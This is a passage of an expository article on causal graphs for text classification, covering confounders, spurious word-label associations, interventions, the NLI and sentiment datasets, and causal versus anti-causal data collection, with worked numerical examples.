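# Causal Models of Text Classification: Confounders, Common Causes of Words, and the Direct Effects of Words on Labels

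## Text classifiers and causal graphs: the background

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, a favourable or an unfavourable review, or one of several diagnoses. Most classifiers are trained on a corpus of labelled texts, in which many words are associated with labels for different reasons. "Not" can go with unfavourable reviews because it turns praise into criticism. The title of a popular film may go with favourable reviews only because the people who mention it are easy to please. A causal model of text classification is a graph of what influences what when the texts and their labels are produced. It helps distinguish these cases, which matters because a classifier needs "not" and would usually do better without the title.

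### Why training uses any word that helps

The standard way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation. Given n texts xᵢ with labels yᵢ, training looks for the function f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ is large when f gives the correct label a low probability. The formula does not represent why a word and a label occur together. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained this way exploits all the correlations in its training data, and that the method assumes the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

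In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000 film reviews, half come from a fan site and half from a site for professional critics. Annotators have read each review and labeled it positive or negative. The fans are generous and often mention *Titanic*, while the critics are harsh and rarely mention it.

| Site | "Titanic" in the review | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | yes | 320 | 80 |
| Fans | no | 80 | 20 |
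| Critics | yes | 20 | 80 |
| Critics | no | 80 | 320 |

Of the 500 reviews with the word "Titanic", 340 (68%) are positive, compared with 160 (32%) of the 500 without it. A classifier with no information can do no better than give every review a probability of one half, for an average log loss of 0.693. If it knows only whether "Titanic" occurs, the loss falls to 0.627 and the accuracy rises from 50% to 68%, so training will use the word. A real classifier also has the rest of the review as input, so training will give "Titanic" weight only if the other words leave some labels in doubt. They often do, as when a review contains faint praise or irony, and the word then lowers the loss because it is evidence of which site the review came from.

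Suppose that a year later the fans have tired of the film and the critics have started comparing every expensive production to it, so the word now appears in 20% of fans' reviews and 80% of critics' reviews. Fans' reviews are still 80% positive and critics' reviews 20% positive. The one-word classifier now gets 32% right, which is worse than chance. This kind of difference between the training data and the data the classifier is used on is called a distribution shift.

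Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, give a medical example. A classifier reads patient records from several hospitals, which differ in how common a disease is and in how their staff write. Formatting marks therefore predict the disease, and accuracy drops at hospitals outside the training set. They say that a spurious correlation arises when some factor is informative about both the text and the label, but its relationship to the label may not hold elsewhere. In the film corpus, the site is such a factor. An association can also vary between settings without being spurious in their sense. "Boring" may count for more in a book review than in a review of a kitchen appliance, but the word is directly relevant to the label in both.

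### Reading a causal graph

In a causal graph, each variable is a node, and an arrow from A to B means that A influences B directly. Greenland and Pearl (2017) stress in *Causal Diagrams* that "directly" is relative to the variables in the graph. An arrow from the site to the label may hide intermediate steps, including the review's other words. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow because it rules out a direct influence. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, but no variable may lead back to itself when the arrows are followed in their direction.

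Every longer path is built from three patterns. They differ in the effect of conditioning on the middle variable, which means looking only at cases where that variable has a particular value.

| Pattern | Example | Can the ends be associated? | Given the middle variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, A → B → C | "not" → what the reader understands → label | yes | no |
| Common cause, A ← B → C | "Titanic" ← site → label | yes | no |
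| Common effect, A → B ← C | "Titanic" → inclusion in the dataset ← label | no | yes |

The site, which influences both a feature of the text and the label, is a confounder of the two.

Selecting data on a common effect of two unrelated variables can create a strong association between them. Take another 1,000 reviews in which "Titanic" and the label are independent, with 250 reviews in each of the four combinations. Suppose an archive keeps a review only if it mentions the film or is positive, which removes the 250 that do neither. Among the remaining 750, half of the reviews with the word are positive, compared with all of the reviews without it. Such selection is hard to notice because, as Greenland and Pearl observe, anyone analyzing a dataset has already conditioned on inclusion in it.

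The rule for reading independence off a graph, known as d-separation, puts these patterns together. Two variables are independent given a set of variables S if S blocks every path between them. In the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), S blocks a path in either of two ways:

- the path has a middle node of a chain or a common cause, and that node is in S;
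- the path has a common effect, and neither that node nor anything downstream of it is in S.

In the graph "Titanic" ← site → label, the only path between the word and the label runs through the site, which is a common cause of both. If S is empty, the path is open, which allows the gap between 68% and 32%. If S contains the site, the path is blocked, so the word and the label must be independent within each site. The data match this, since fan reviews are 80% positive with or without the word, and critics' reviews are 20% positive either way.

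The rule has two limits. First, an open path allows an association but does not guarantee one, since influences can cancel. Second, different graphs can imply the same independences. For example, the counts above fit "Titanic" → site → label just as well. We can rule that graph out because we know that a reviewer belongs to a site before writing the review, but the counts don't contain that information. So part of the graph has to come from knowledge outside the data.

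### Seeing a word, setting it, and imagining it otherwise

P(Y | X) is the probability of the label among texts in which we observe the feature. P(Y | do(X)) is its probability when someone sets the feature from outside, for instance by editing "Titanic" into reviews chosen at random. A review that mentions *Titanic* is probably by a fan, so we can learn about the word's causes by observing it. When an editor has inserted the word, we learn nothing from it about those causes, such as the site. In the graph, an intervention on a variable deletes every arrow into it and leaves the other arrows unchanged.

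In the film corpus the joint distribution factorises as P(site) × P("Titanic" | site) × P(label | site). An intervention on the word replaces the middle factor, and the others stay as they were:

P(positive | do("Titanic")) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Taking the word out of every review also gives 0.5. The whole difference of 36 percentage points comes from the site. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example with the same structure, in which a potassium deficiency makes a woman eat bananas and also gives her migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she is observed to eat a banana and 0.26 when an intervention makes her eat one.

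Both quantities describe populations, but we often want to know about a single text. If a review was labelled "negative", its counterfactual label is the one it would have got with one word different. *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a note that tabulates Judea Pearl's scheme, puts counterfactual questions on their own level, above seeing and doing, and calls the activity imagining. To answer such a question, we first use everything we know about the actual case (here the other words and the label it received), then change the one word and work out the resulting label.

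A word's average effect across a population of texts can be zero even when its counterfactual effect on each text is not. Suppose a corpus consists in equal parts of "the film is good", "the film is not good", "the film is bad" and "the film is not bad", with the obvious labels. Half the reviews are positive whether we put "not" into all of them or remove it from all of them, so the average effect of "not" is zero. The word also has no association with the label, although the causal graph has an arrow from the word to the label. Yet adding or removing "not" reverses the label of every text.

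Counterfactuals are difficult to study because nobody observes both outcomes for the same case. This problem is somewhat easier to handle with text, because one can edit a copy of a review and have another person label it. Where readers mostly agree, that label is a good estimate of what the first reader would have given the edited copy.

### The tasks and datasets

Sentiment analysis of reviews, the task in the film example, means deciding whether a review is positive or negative, or predicting its star rating. It is convenient for testing methods because most readers have firm intuitions about which words should matter.

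In natural language inference (NLI), a classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) describes the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 such pairs. The premises are captions of photographs, and workers on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses.

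The Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI) followed because captions describe little beyond concrete scenes. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. They often wrote the incorrect one by negating the premise, which is one source of the link between negation words and contradiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training set, so the corpus has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched" one from the others.

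HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) is a challenge set, meaning test data built so that a particular shortcut fails. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Training does little to discourage this rule, since they counted 2,158 training pairs that support it and 261 that contradict it. They used templates to generate 30,000 pairs, and in half of these the rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the wrong answer. For example, the rule wrongly predicts that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they tested did well on MNLI but mostly scored under 10% on the half where the shortcuts fail, although guessing gets 50% because HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

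Those models are old, but the test is still in use. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tunes LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI and uses HANS to check whether they have learned the shortcut.

### Effect on the label, effect on the prediction

When people ask whether a word "matters" to a classification, they often conflate whether changing the word changes the true label with whether it changes the model's prediction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) explicitly distinguishes the two. Tests on models concern the prediction, while people's intuitions about what should happen concern the label. In the paper's example, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review changes the predicted star rating. This looks like a fault only because we believe that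 the real rating would have stayed the same.

Whether a model's prediction should change when a word changes depends on the word. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, call a model non-robust if its prediction changes when someone swaps "Titanic" for another film title, since the title has no effect on the sentiment. If the prediction never changes when someone deletes "not", the model has missed a word that readers use to judge the sentiment.

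Neither answer follows from an association in the corpus. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, note that the odds of contradiction in MNLI are 2.86 times as high for pairs with "never" as for pairs without it, and that this alone does not show whether a model relies on the word. They trained two pretrained language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI, then had another language model rewrite examples to remove a suspect surface pattern while keeping the meaning. BERT's predictions shifted for nine of ten patterns and RoBERTa's for six. The patterns tied to contradiction affected BERT's predictions but not RoBERTa's, although both models had trained on the same corpus. On sentiment data, the procedure found correlated patterns but none that the models exploited. This is fairly direct evidence that one has to test the model itself, and that a result for one model does not carry over to another.

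A word's effect on the prediction is also easier to measure than its effect on the label. The prediction depends only on the text, so anyone with the model can edit a word, run the model again and compare the results. The site of a review can affect the prediction only through the words. The label depends on people and on whatever else went into making the corpus, so measuring a word's effect on it requires either new annotations or a causal graph that the researcher is willing to defend.

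A text may not have a single true label for a word to affect. In MNLI's test and development data, the label is the majority vote of five people, who were unanimous on only 58% of the pairs. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 MNLI predictions by the largest Llama 3.1 model, focusing on those counted as errors, and found some ambiguity in every example. For pairs like these, a word's effect on the label can only mean a change in how many readers would choose each answer.

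## Drawing the graph: a common cause of the words and the paths to the label

To work out a word's effect on the label from an existing corpus, a researcher has to commit to a causal graph. Joshi and colleagues propose one that can serve as a starting point for most classification tasks. Its nodes are:

- the words X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, where Xᵢ might record whether "Titanic" occurs in the text;
- the label Y;
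- a common cause C of the words, meaning whatever produced the text as a whole.

They suggest that C could be the writer, the meaning of the sentence, or a probabilistic grammar, which is a set of rules that generates sentences by random choices. C has an arrow to every word, and no word has an arrow to another word. By d-separation, the words are therefore independent of each other given C:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | C) = P(X₁ | C) × … × P(Xₙ | C)

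If "Titanic" and "iceberg" often occur in the same review, C is the only possible explanation under this graph.

Each word may also have an arrow to the label Y, depending on the task and on what the words mean. For sentiment analysis, one would draw an arrow from "not" to Y but omit the one from "Titanic".

### When the common cause also influences the label

C confounds a word and the label if it influences the label other than through the words. Whether it does depends on where the labels come from. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, also use a graph in which the features share an unobserved common cause, but theirs has no arrow from C to Y. They assume that annotators label an object, such as a photograph, from what they see, so its origin can influence the label only through its features. A corpus of reviews fits this description if the annotators saw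 only the text.

Many corpora don't fit it. On a review site, the label is often the reviewer's own star rating. The reviewer's opinion of the film produces both the rating and the text, and the text may not express all of that opinion. *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a corpus of 50,000 labelled reviews, contains at most 30 reviews of any one film, because ratings of the same film tend to be correlated. Its training and test sets also cover different films, so a classifier gains little by memorising terms specific to one film. In the graph, the film is a confounder and belongs to C, because it influences both which names appear in the review and how the reviewer rates the film.

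An arrow from C to Y can also appear because the label reflects more text than the classifier receives. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, split reviews of Kindle products into sentences and gave each sentence the rating of the whole review. They checked 500 labels by hand and found 484 correct. The other 16 came from something outside the sentence. Cutting long texts to fit a model's maximum input length has the same effect. The missing words still influence the label, but they are no longer among X₁ to Xₙ, so in the graph of the shortened text their influence becomes part of the arrow from C to Y.

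### Three paths between a word and the label

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways a word and a label can depend on each other. In type 1 dependence, C influences both. In their example, search engines return positive reviews for famous films, which links the word "Titanic" to positive labels. (This is strictly a case of selection, because the search engine's choice of reviews depends on both the film's fame and the review's verdict. An arrow from C to Y fits better if famous films actually get higher ratings.) In type 2 dependence, the word influences the label, as "not" does when it negates an adjective.

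The size of an association doesn't show which kind it is. A standard example of type 1 dependence, from Wang and Culotta, is the word "Spielberg". It goes with positive reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films are well liked, but a classifier that relies on it will misjudge the reviews if he makes a bad film. Wang and Culotta trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression on word counts, on sentences from film reviews. The name "Seagal", after an actor in martial-arts films, received a larger weight as a sign of a negative review than the word "failure".

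One word can have both kinds of dependence. In NLI, "not" can itself make a hypothesis contradict its premise. But crowdworkers told to write a false sentence also tend to negate the premise, and if nobody else checks the pair, that same instruction determines the label, which adds confounding. "Love" is probably another such word. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that IMDB film reviews containing it are 18.4% more likely to have a positive label. The word expresses the verdict in "I love this film", but it only gives the genre in "a love story", where any association with the label comes from how people rate romances.

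The graph contains a third path, Xᵢ ← C → Xⱼ → Y, on which C influences another word and that word influences the label. Reviewers of a famous film might write "Titanic" more often and also write "brilliant" more often. "Titanic" then goes with positive labels even if C has no arrow to Y and annotators judge nothing but the text. Joshi and colleagues assume this path away in a footnote, while conceding that the grammar of natural language makes the assumption untrue in general. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, builds a toy model in which it is the only source of non-causal association. In his model X₁ names the thing under review, for example a pizza, and X₂ and X₃ contain the verdict on it. The association between X₁ and the label is then

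P(Y | X₁) = Σ P(Y | X₂, X₃) × P(X₂, X₃ | X₁),

where the sum runs over all values of X₂ and X₃. X₁ appears only in the last factor, so it predicts the label only to the extent that it predicts the other words.

| Path | Example | Do the other words block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Xᵢ → Y | "not" → label | no |
| Xᵢ ← C → Y | "Titanic" ← film → reviewer's rating | no |
| Xᵢ ← C → Xⱼ → Y | "Titanic" ← film → "brilliant" → label | yes |

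The last column follows from d-separation. Conditioning on another word Xⱼ blocks the path through it, because Xⱼ is the middle of the chain C → Xⱼ → Y. On the path Xᵢ ← C → Y, the only middle node is C. The other words can provide evidence about C, but they block this path only if they determine C completely.

The distinction matters because a classifier sees all the words at once. Joshi and colleagues equate type 1 dependence with what Veitch and colleagues call a "purely spurious" association, but the two are not quite the same. Veitch and colleagues are describing the association between the label and a variable that should not matter, such as a film's fame. The association is purely spurious if, once we know the fame and the part of the text that fame does not influence, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. If fame makes reviewers write "brilliant", this condition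 fails because "brilliant" still helps predict the label, but "Titanic" has no more effect on the label than before.

### Why an ideal classifier would still use "Titanic"

The classifier with the lowest possible average log loss on the training distribution gives each text x the probability P(Y | x). We can split this probability by the value of C:

P(Y | x) = Σ P(Y | x, c) × P(c | x), summed over the values c of C.

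Without an arrow from C to Y, P(Y | x, c) is the same for every c and depends only on the words that have arrows to the label. The sum then equals that probability and does not depend on "Titanic". With an arrow from C to Y, the sum also depends on P(c | x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × … × P(xₙ | c). Every word that is more common under one value of C than another, including "Titanic", therefore affects P(c | x).

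To put numbers on this, let C record only whether the film under review is famous, and let the label be the reviewer's rating. Half of the reviews are about famous films. "Titanic" occurs in 20% of the reviews of famous films and in 2% of the others. Famous films get positive ratings 80% of the time and other films 40% of the time, whether or not the review contains "Titanic". Then

P(positive | "Titanic") = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.084 / 0.11 = 0.764

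P(positive | no "Titanic") = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.516 / 0.89 = 0.580

P(positive | do("Titanic")) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

Removing "Titanic" from every review also gives 0.6. Famous films account for 91% of the reviews that contain the word, but their share stays at 50% if an editor inserts it into every review.

These figures ignore the other words. They also hold within a group of reviews whose other words are the same, provided that those words leave fame and the verdict as uncertain as they are here. If the other words are better evidence of fame, "Titanic" changes the probability of a positive rating less. For example, if they already make it 99% certain that the film is famous, "Titanic" raises that probability only from 0.795 to 0.800.

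As in the corpus from the two sites, the word helps the classifier in training but hurts it after a shift. In training, it lowers the average log loss only to 0.666, from 0.673 for a classifier that always predicts 0.6. If the 0.8 and the 0.4 swap in deployment, so that reviewers prefer obscure films, P(positive | "Titanic") falls to 0.436. The loss of the classifier that uses the word then rises to 0.696, while the other classifier's stays at 0.673.

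The relation between fame and the label is not the only thing that can change. Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish three changes, which look like this in the example:

| Change in deployment | P(positive given "Titanic") | P(positive given no "Titanic") | P(positive) after setting the word either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.580 | 0.600 |
| Effect of fame on the label: 0.8 and 0.4 swap | 0.436 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
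| Link from fame to the word: 0.2 and 0.02 swap | 0.436 | 0.620 | 0.600 |
| Famous films become 10% of the corpus | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.440 |

No one can tell the two swaps apart from counts of the word and the label alone, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who knows which films are famous. If the link from fame to the word has changed, famous films still get positive ratings 80% of the time, so fame remains a good predictor. If the effect of fame on the rating has changed, fame has become a misleading predictor. A change in how common famous films are affects neither mechanism, but it still alters the best prediction from the words. Veitch and colleagues give an example in which the confounder is the type of product, and books are rare in the training data but common in deployment.

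Grunenwald and colleagues added an artificial confounder to real texts to test the effect of changing its link to the words. A coin toss influenced the label and determined which tokens they planted in each text. They planted the wrong tokens in 1% of the texts in one half of the training data, 10% in the other half, and all of the texts in the test data. The accuracy of a classifier with standard training fell from 87% to 50% on book reviews, from 86% to 24% on news articles and from 74% to 62% on descriptions of film plots. These are worst cases, since a link in natural text will seldom reverse completely.

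### When the other words settle the label

The same association between "Titanic" and the label can arise without an arrow from C to Y. Suppose fame influences only the words. "Brilliant" appears in 80% of reviews of famous films and 40% of other reviews, and annotators label a review positive exactly when it contains "brilliant". The proportion of positive reviews is still 0.764 among those with "Titanic" and 0.580 among those without it. But "brilliant" alone determines the label, so the ideal classifier ignores "Titanic". If the 80% and 40% were swapped, that classifier would still be correct on every review.

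A trained classifier may still use the title. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this case with artificial data in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Each example had 300 numbers. One was equal to the label (1 or −1), another was ten times as large and had the same sign as the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. It got all of them right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the large number agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

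This happens because many classifiers fit such training data perfectly, and gradient descent on log loss tends towards the one with the smallest weights that keep every example at least a given distance from the decision boundary. A small weight on the large number is enough to classify 90% of the examples, and the classifier can fit the remaining 10% by memorising their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when the unreliable feature is strong and large enough, and that it can happen even with fewer weights than examples. Which words count as "large" to a language model is an open question, but the result means that standard training may not ignore "Titanic" even when the graph has no arrow from C to Y.

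Experiments with real names are harder to interpret. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted one actor's name in positive IMDB reviews and another's in negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 on about 25,000 reviews. Names in only 0.3% of the reviews were enough to have a large effect:

| True label | Accuracy with original name | With the name from positive reviews | With the name from negative reviews |
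|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

With names in 1% of the reviews, the model misclassified every test review that had the contrary name. Because the names always agreed with the label in training, an ideal classifier for that distribution would also have trusted them, so these errors need not mean that the model failed to read the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues had also cut the reviews down to two sentences, which often left the verdict unclear. The experiment therefore mainly shows how few examples a model needs to pick up such a word. Even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy on reviews with the contrary name fell by 4 percentage points.

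Grunenwald and colleagues used the same kind of data, with names in 5% of the reviews. The names agreed with the label 85% of the time in one half of the training data and 100% of the time in the other. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model. Its accuracy was 76% on unaltered reviews, 87% with a name that matched the label and 57% with a misleading one. That drop is smaller than the one far fewer names caused in GPT-2, so how heavily a classifier uses a name depends on the model and the training as well as the corpus.

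### A word that changes the label

For the direct case, take reviews that contain either "good" or "bad" and may also contain "not". A review is positive if exactly one of "good" and "not" is present, which makes "good" and "not bad" positive and "bad" and "not good" negative. "Good" occurs in 70% of the reviews, and "not" is independent of it. Then

P(positive | "not") = P("bad") = 0.3

P(positive | no "not") = P("good") = 0.7

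Setting the word "not" gives the same results as observing it, because the arrow from "not" to the label Y is the only open path between them. "Not" is independent of the adjective, and C has no arrow to Y.

However, the average effect of "not" is no more stable than the association of "Titanic" with the label. If P("good") is g, adding "not" changes the probability of a positive label from g to 1 − g. When g = 0.5, as in the corpus of four sentences about a film, the average effect is zero. If g drops to 0.3 because the films in deployment are worse, "not" raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.7, and a classifier that had learned only that "not" predicts a negative label would fail.

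The remedy is different, however. A classifier that uses "not" together with the adjective classifies every review correctly, whatever g is, while one that ignores "not" misclassifies every review that contains it. Joshi and colleagues give two reasons why a model may rely too heavily on "not". The training data may contain "not" only in negative examples, or the model may not have learned how "not" combines with other words, as in double negation. More balanced data would help with the first problem, but the second requires enough examples of the rare combinations.

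In practice "not" will rarely be independent of the adjective. Suppose that writers like the phrase "not bad" and seldom write "not good":

| Phrase | Reviews | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 630 | positive |
| "not good" | 70 | negative |
| "bad" | 180 | negative |
| "not bad" | 120 | positive |

Of the 190 reviews with "not", 63% are positive, compared with 78% of the 810 without it. If an editor inserts "not" into every review that lacks it, only the 300 reviews with "bad" are positive. If the editor instead removes "not" everywhere, only the 700 with "good" are positive. The association between "not" and a positive label is therefore −15 percentage points, while the average effect is −40. The path through the adjective offsets most of the effect, because "not" tends to occur next to "bad". Conditioning on the adjective blocks that path, and among reviews with the same adjective, "not"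 always reverses the label.

We can expect relations like the one between "not bad" and a positive label to last longer than the one between fame and ratings because, as Eisenstein points out, how often people use words and constructions is more likely to change between settings than what the words mean. He connects this with the hypothesis that a change of setting usually affects only a few parts of a causal system. This generalisation is plausible, but a corpus can't establish it in advance, and slang is an obvious exception.

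### Where the assumptions are weak

Whether the words are independent given C depends on what C is. If C is only the writer or the film, they are not independent, because a writer who has just written "did not" can continue with "like" but not "liked". We can make them independent by choosing a richer C, in the extreme case the exact sentence the writer has in mind. But that C fixes every word, so no two texts with the same C differ in "not", and we cannot compare texts with and without it. A useful C lies between these extremes.

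If one word does influence another, the graph needs an arrow from the first to the second. A writer who has written "not" may be more likely to go on with "but" and a word of praise. The effect of "not" on the label then runs partly through that later praise. Conditioning on the rest of the text removes this part and leaves the direct effect, which is the change in the label when only "not" changes. This is the right quantity for an editor who alters a single word, but not for working out how the label would have turned out if the writer had started the sentence differently.

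Words may also depend on each other so strongly that the data can't separate their effects. Wang and Jordan observe that in text and images some features are nearly functions of the others. Suppose "Titanic" occurs in exactly those training reviews that mention Leonardo DiCaprio. A classifier that uses the title and one that uses the actor could make the same predictions on all the training data, but they would differ on a review of another of his films. The training data determine P(Y | x) only for combinations of words that occur in them, so although conditioning on the other words blocks a path in theory, there may be no cases to compare.

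A "word" in the graph may stand for a larger feature, such as a named entity or the length of the text. Joshi and colleagues say that their analysis carries over to these, and Eisenstein notes that a phrase of several words can act like a single word. But it is less clear what it means to set such a feature. One can shorten a review by cutting the praise or by cutting the plot summary, with different consequences for the label. Wang and Jordan therefore don't give a feature f(X) its own node. They define setting it to z as a choice among whole texts:

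P(Y | do(f(X) = z)) = Σₓ P(Y | x) × Σ_c P(x | c, f(X) = z) × P(c)

The formula gives the distribution of labels people would assign if we drew C from its usual distribution and then drew a text with the feature from those C would produce. This answer is definite, but it depends on which texts C tends to produce. The formula also relies on the paper's assumption that C has no arrow to Y. If the label is the reviewer's own rating, P(Y | x) has to become P(Y | x, c).

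Finally, replacing a word can change what the rest of the text means. "I laughed from beginning to end" is praise in a review of a comedy but an insult in a review of a horror film. Changing the genre word reverses the label, even though the word seems unrelated to the verdict, so it has a direct effect in such reviews. A title can also have a direct effect. Joshi and colleagues mention the sentence "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", in which the verdict depends entirely on the title. Leaving out the arrow from "Titanic" to the label therefore assumes that such sentences are rare in the corpus, which one can check by reading a sample of the reviews that contain the word.

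## Deciding which way the arrows point and where the association comes from

In the graph so far, every arrow between a word and the label points to the label. That suits product reviews that shoppers mark "helpful" after reading them. But when crowdworkers are told to write a sentence that contradicts a given premise, the label "contradiction" exists before the sentence and influences its words.

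*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the two situations. Causal learning predicts an effect from its cause, such as the votes from the review. Anti-causal learning predicts a cause from its effect, such as the crowdworker's instruction from the sentence. We can tell which one applies by imagining an intervention. Editing a review before publication may change its votes, but adding votes afterwards doesn't change the text. Giving the crowdworker a different instruction leads to a different sentence, but editing the finished sentence doesn't change the instruction.

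### What the order of collection implies

Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, give the rule of thumb that whichever came first, the text or the label, is usually the cause, provided that whoever produced the other worked from it. The causal direction can therefore differ between corpora for the same task, as it does in question answering. For SQuAD, annotators started from a piece of text and wrote a question that it answers, so predicting the answer is anti-causal. For Natural Questions, annotators started from search queries and looked for the answers, which makes the same prediction causal.

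Jin and colleagues claim that the direction affects which training techniques work. They rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process producing a cause and the process turning it into an effect share no information. If the text is the cause, P(text) contains no information about P(label | text), so a million extra reviews without votes should not help a classifier predict votes. If the label is the cause, the texts are a mixture:

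P(text) = Σ P(text | label) × P(label), summed over the labels.

If the label causes the text, unlabelled texts may form clusters that correspond to the labels, and a classifier can learn from those clusters. Domain adaptation, which means adjusting a model from one source of text to another, should instead work better when the text causes the label. P(label | text) then stays the same when only the texts change, whereas it may change if the text is the effect.

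To test this, Jin and colleagues collected published results and sorted them by direction:

| Technique | Mean gain, causal tasks | Mean gain, anti-causal tasks | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding unlabelled text | 0.04 points (55 results) | 1.70 points (50 results) | 0.011 |
| Domain adaptation | 5.18 points (22 results) | 1.26 points (11 results) | 0.023 |

Both differences go the predicted way. But the causal tasks include parsing and summarisation, while the anti-causal tasks include review sentiment, so some other difference between the tasks could be responsible. The gains from unlabelled text on causal tasks also had a standard deviation of 4.23 points. A gain on one corpus is therefore poor evidence of that corpus's direction, although Jin and colleagues suggest using it that way.

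They also tested the principle more directly on six sets of translated sentences for which they knew the original language. Compressing the originals first, and then the translations given the originals, should take fewer bits than the reverse. It did in five of the six sets. For English originals with Spanish translations, it took 2,080 kilobits, compared with 2,427 for the reverse. This supports the principle for translation, but a label with two or three values is very different from a sentence. Their most useful advice is probably to record the direction when collecting the data.

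### Why sentiment can go either way

Jin and colleagues classify review sentiment as anti-causal because the writer's opinion leads to the text. *CausalSent* draws the arrows from the words to the sentiment, and the writer's intention reaches the label only through the text. Eisenstein also treats the text as the cause, but he notes that one could frame the problem in either direction, depending on whether one thinks of the writer or an annotator.

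Much of this disagreement comes from using "sentiment" for three variables: the reviewer's opinion, the reviewer's star rating, and the judgement of an annotator who reads the review. Only the annotator's judgement is an effect of the text. By the intervention test, the text and the star rating don't cause each other, since both come from the opinion. Veitch and colleagues treat the rating as the cause of the text, which is a reasonable approximation if the rating records the opinion accurately. The graph in *CausalSent* fits annotators' labels better than IMDB labels, which come from the reviewers' own ratings.

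Some reviewers may also write first and choose the rating afterwards. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to tell which came first by using a finding from psychology that people's memories of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end. They scored the sentiment of each sentence from 1 to 5. They took the review to have led to the rating if the star rating was closer to the average of all the sentences, and the rating to have come first if it was closer to the average of the most extreme sentence and the last one. By this measure, the review came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

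This is weak evidence about any single review. One of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a four-star review of a casino bar, counts as text-first because the average score of all its sentences, 3.91, is closer to four than the average of its most extreme and last sentences, 3.14. But the last sentence, which scored 1.60, recommends ordering extra dipping sauce because one portion isn't enough, and most people would read that as praise. If that sentence had scored 4.5, the averages would have been 4.49 and 4.59, almost equally far from four. Lyu and colleagues also could not ask the reviewers what they had done, so nobody knows how often the method is right.

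Whether a label comes from the writer or a reader matters in practice because the two often differ. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 people to label the emotions in their own social media posts and had other people label the same posts. Agreement between the writers' and readers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

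In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) also compared readers with each other. On posts that combined text and a picture, readers agreed with the author at an average F1 score of 0.47 and with one another at 0.57, where 1 is perfect. For joy, the scores were 0.58 and 0.82. So readers share an interpretation that differs from the author's account. The gap is probably smaller for star ratings, since reviewers usually want readers to know their verdict.

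In an anti-causal corpus, no word affects the recorded label, including "not". If someone deletes "not" from a published review, the reviewer's star rating stays the same. People who say that "not" changes the label mean the label a reader would give the edited text. A researcher measuring a word's direct effect therefore has to specify whose label they mean, and will usually need readers' labels even if the corpus contains only writers' labels. "Not" is still just as useful to the classifier, because the writer chose it to express the opinion the classifier has to recover.

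### Splitting the text by what influences what

It would be hopeless to draw a node for every topic, tone and turn of phrase in a text. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by choosing one variable Z that should not affect the prediction, such as a film's genre, and dividing the text X by its relation to Z and to the label Y:

- the Z-free part, which Z does not influence;
- the Y-free part, which has no causal link to Y, although Z may influence it;
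- the shared part, which Z influences and which also has a causal link to Y.

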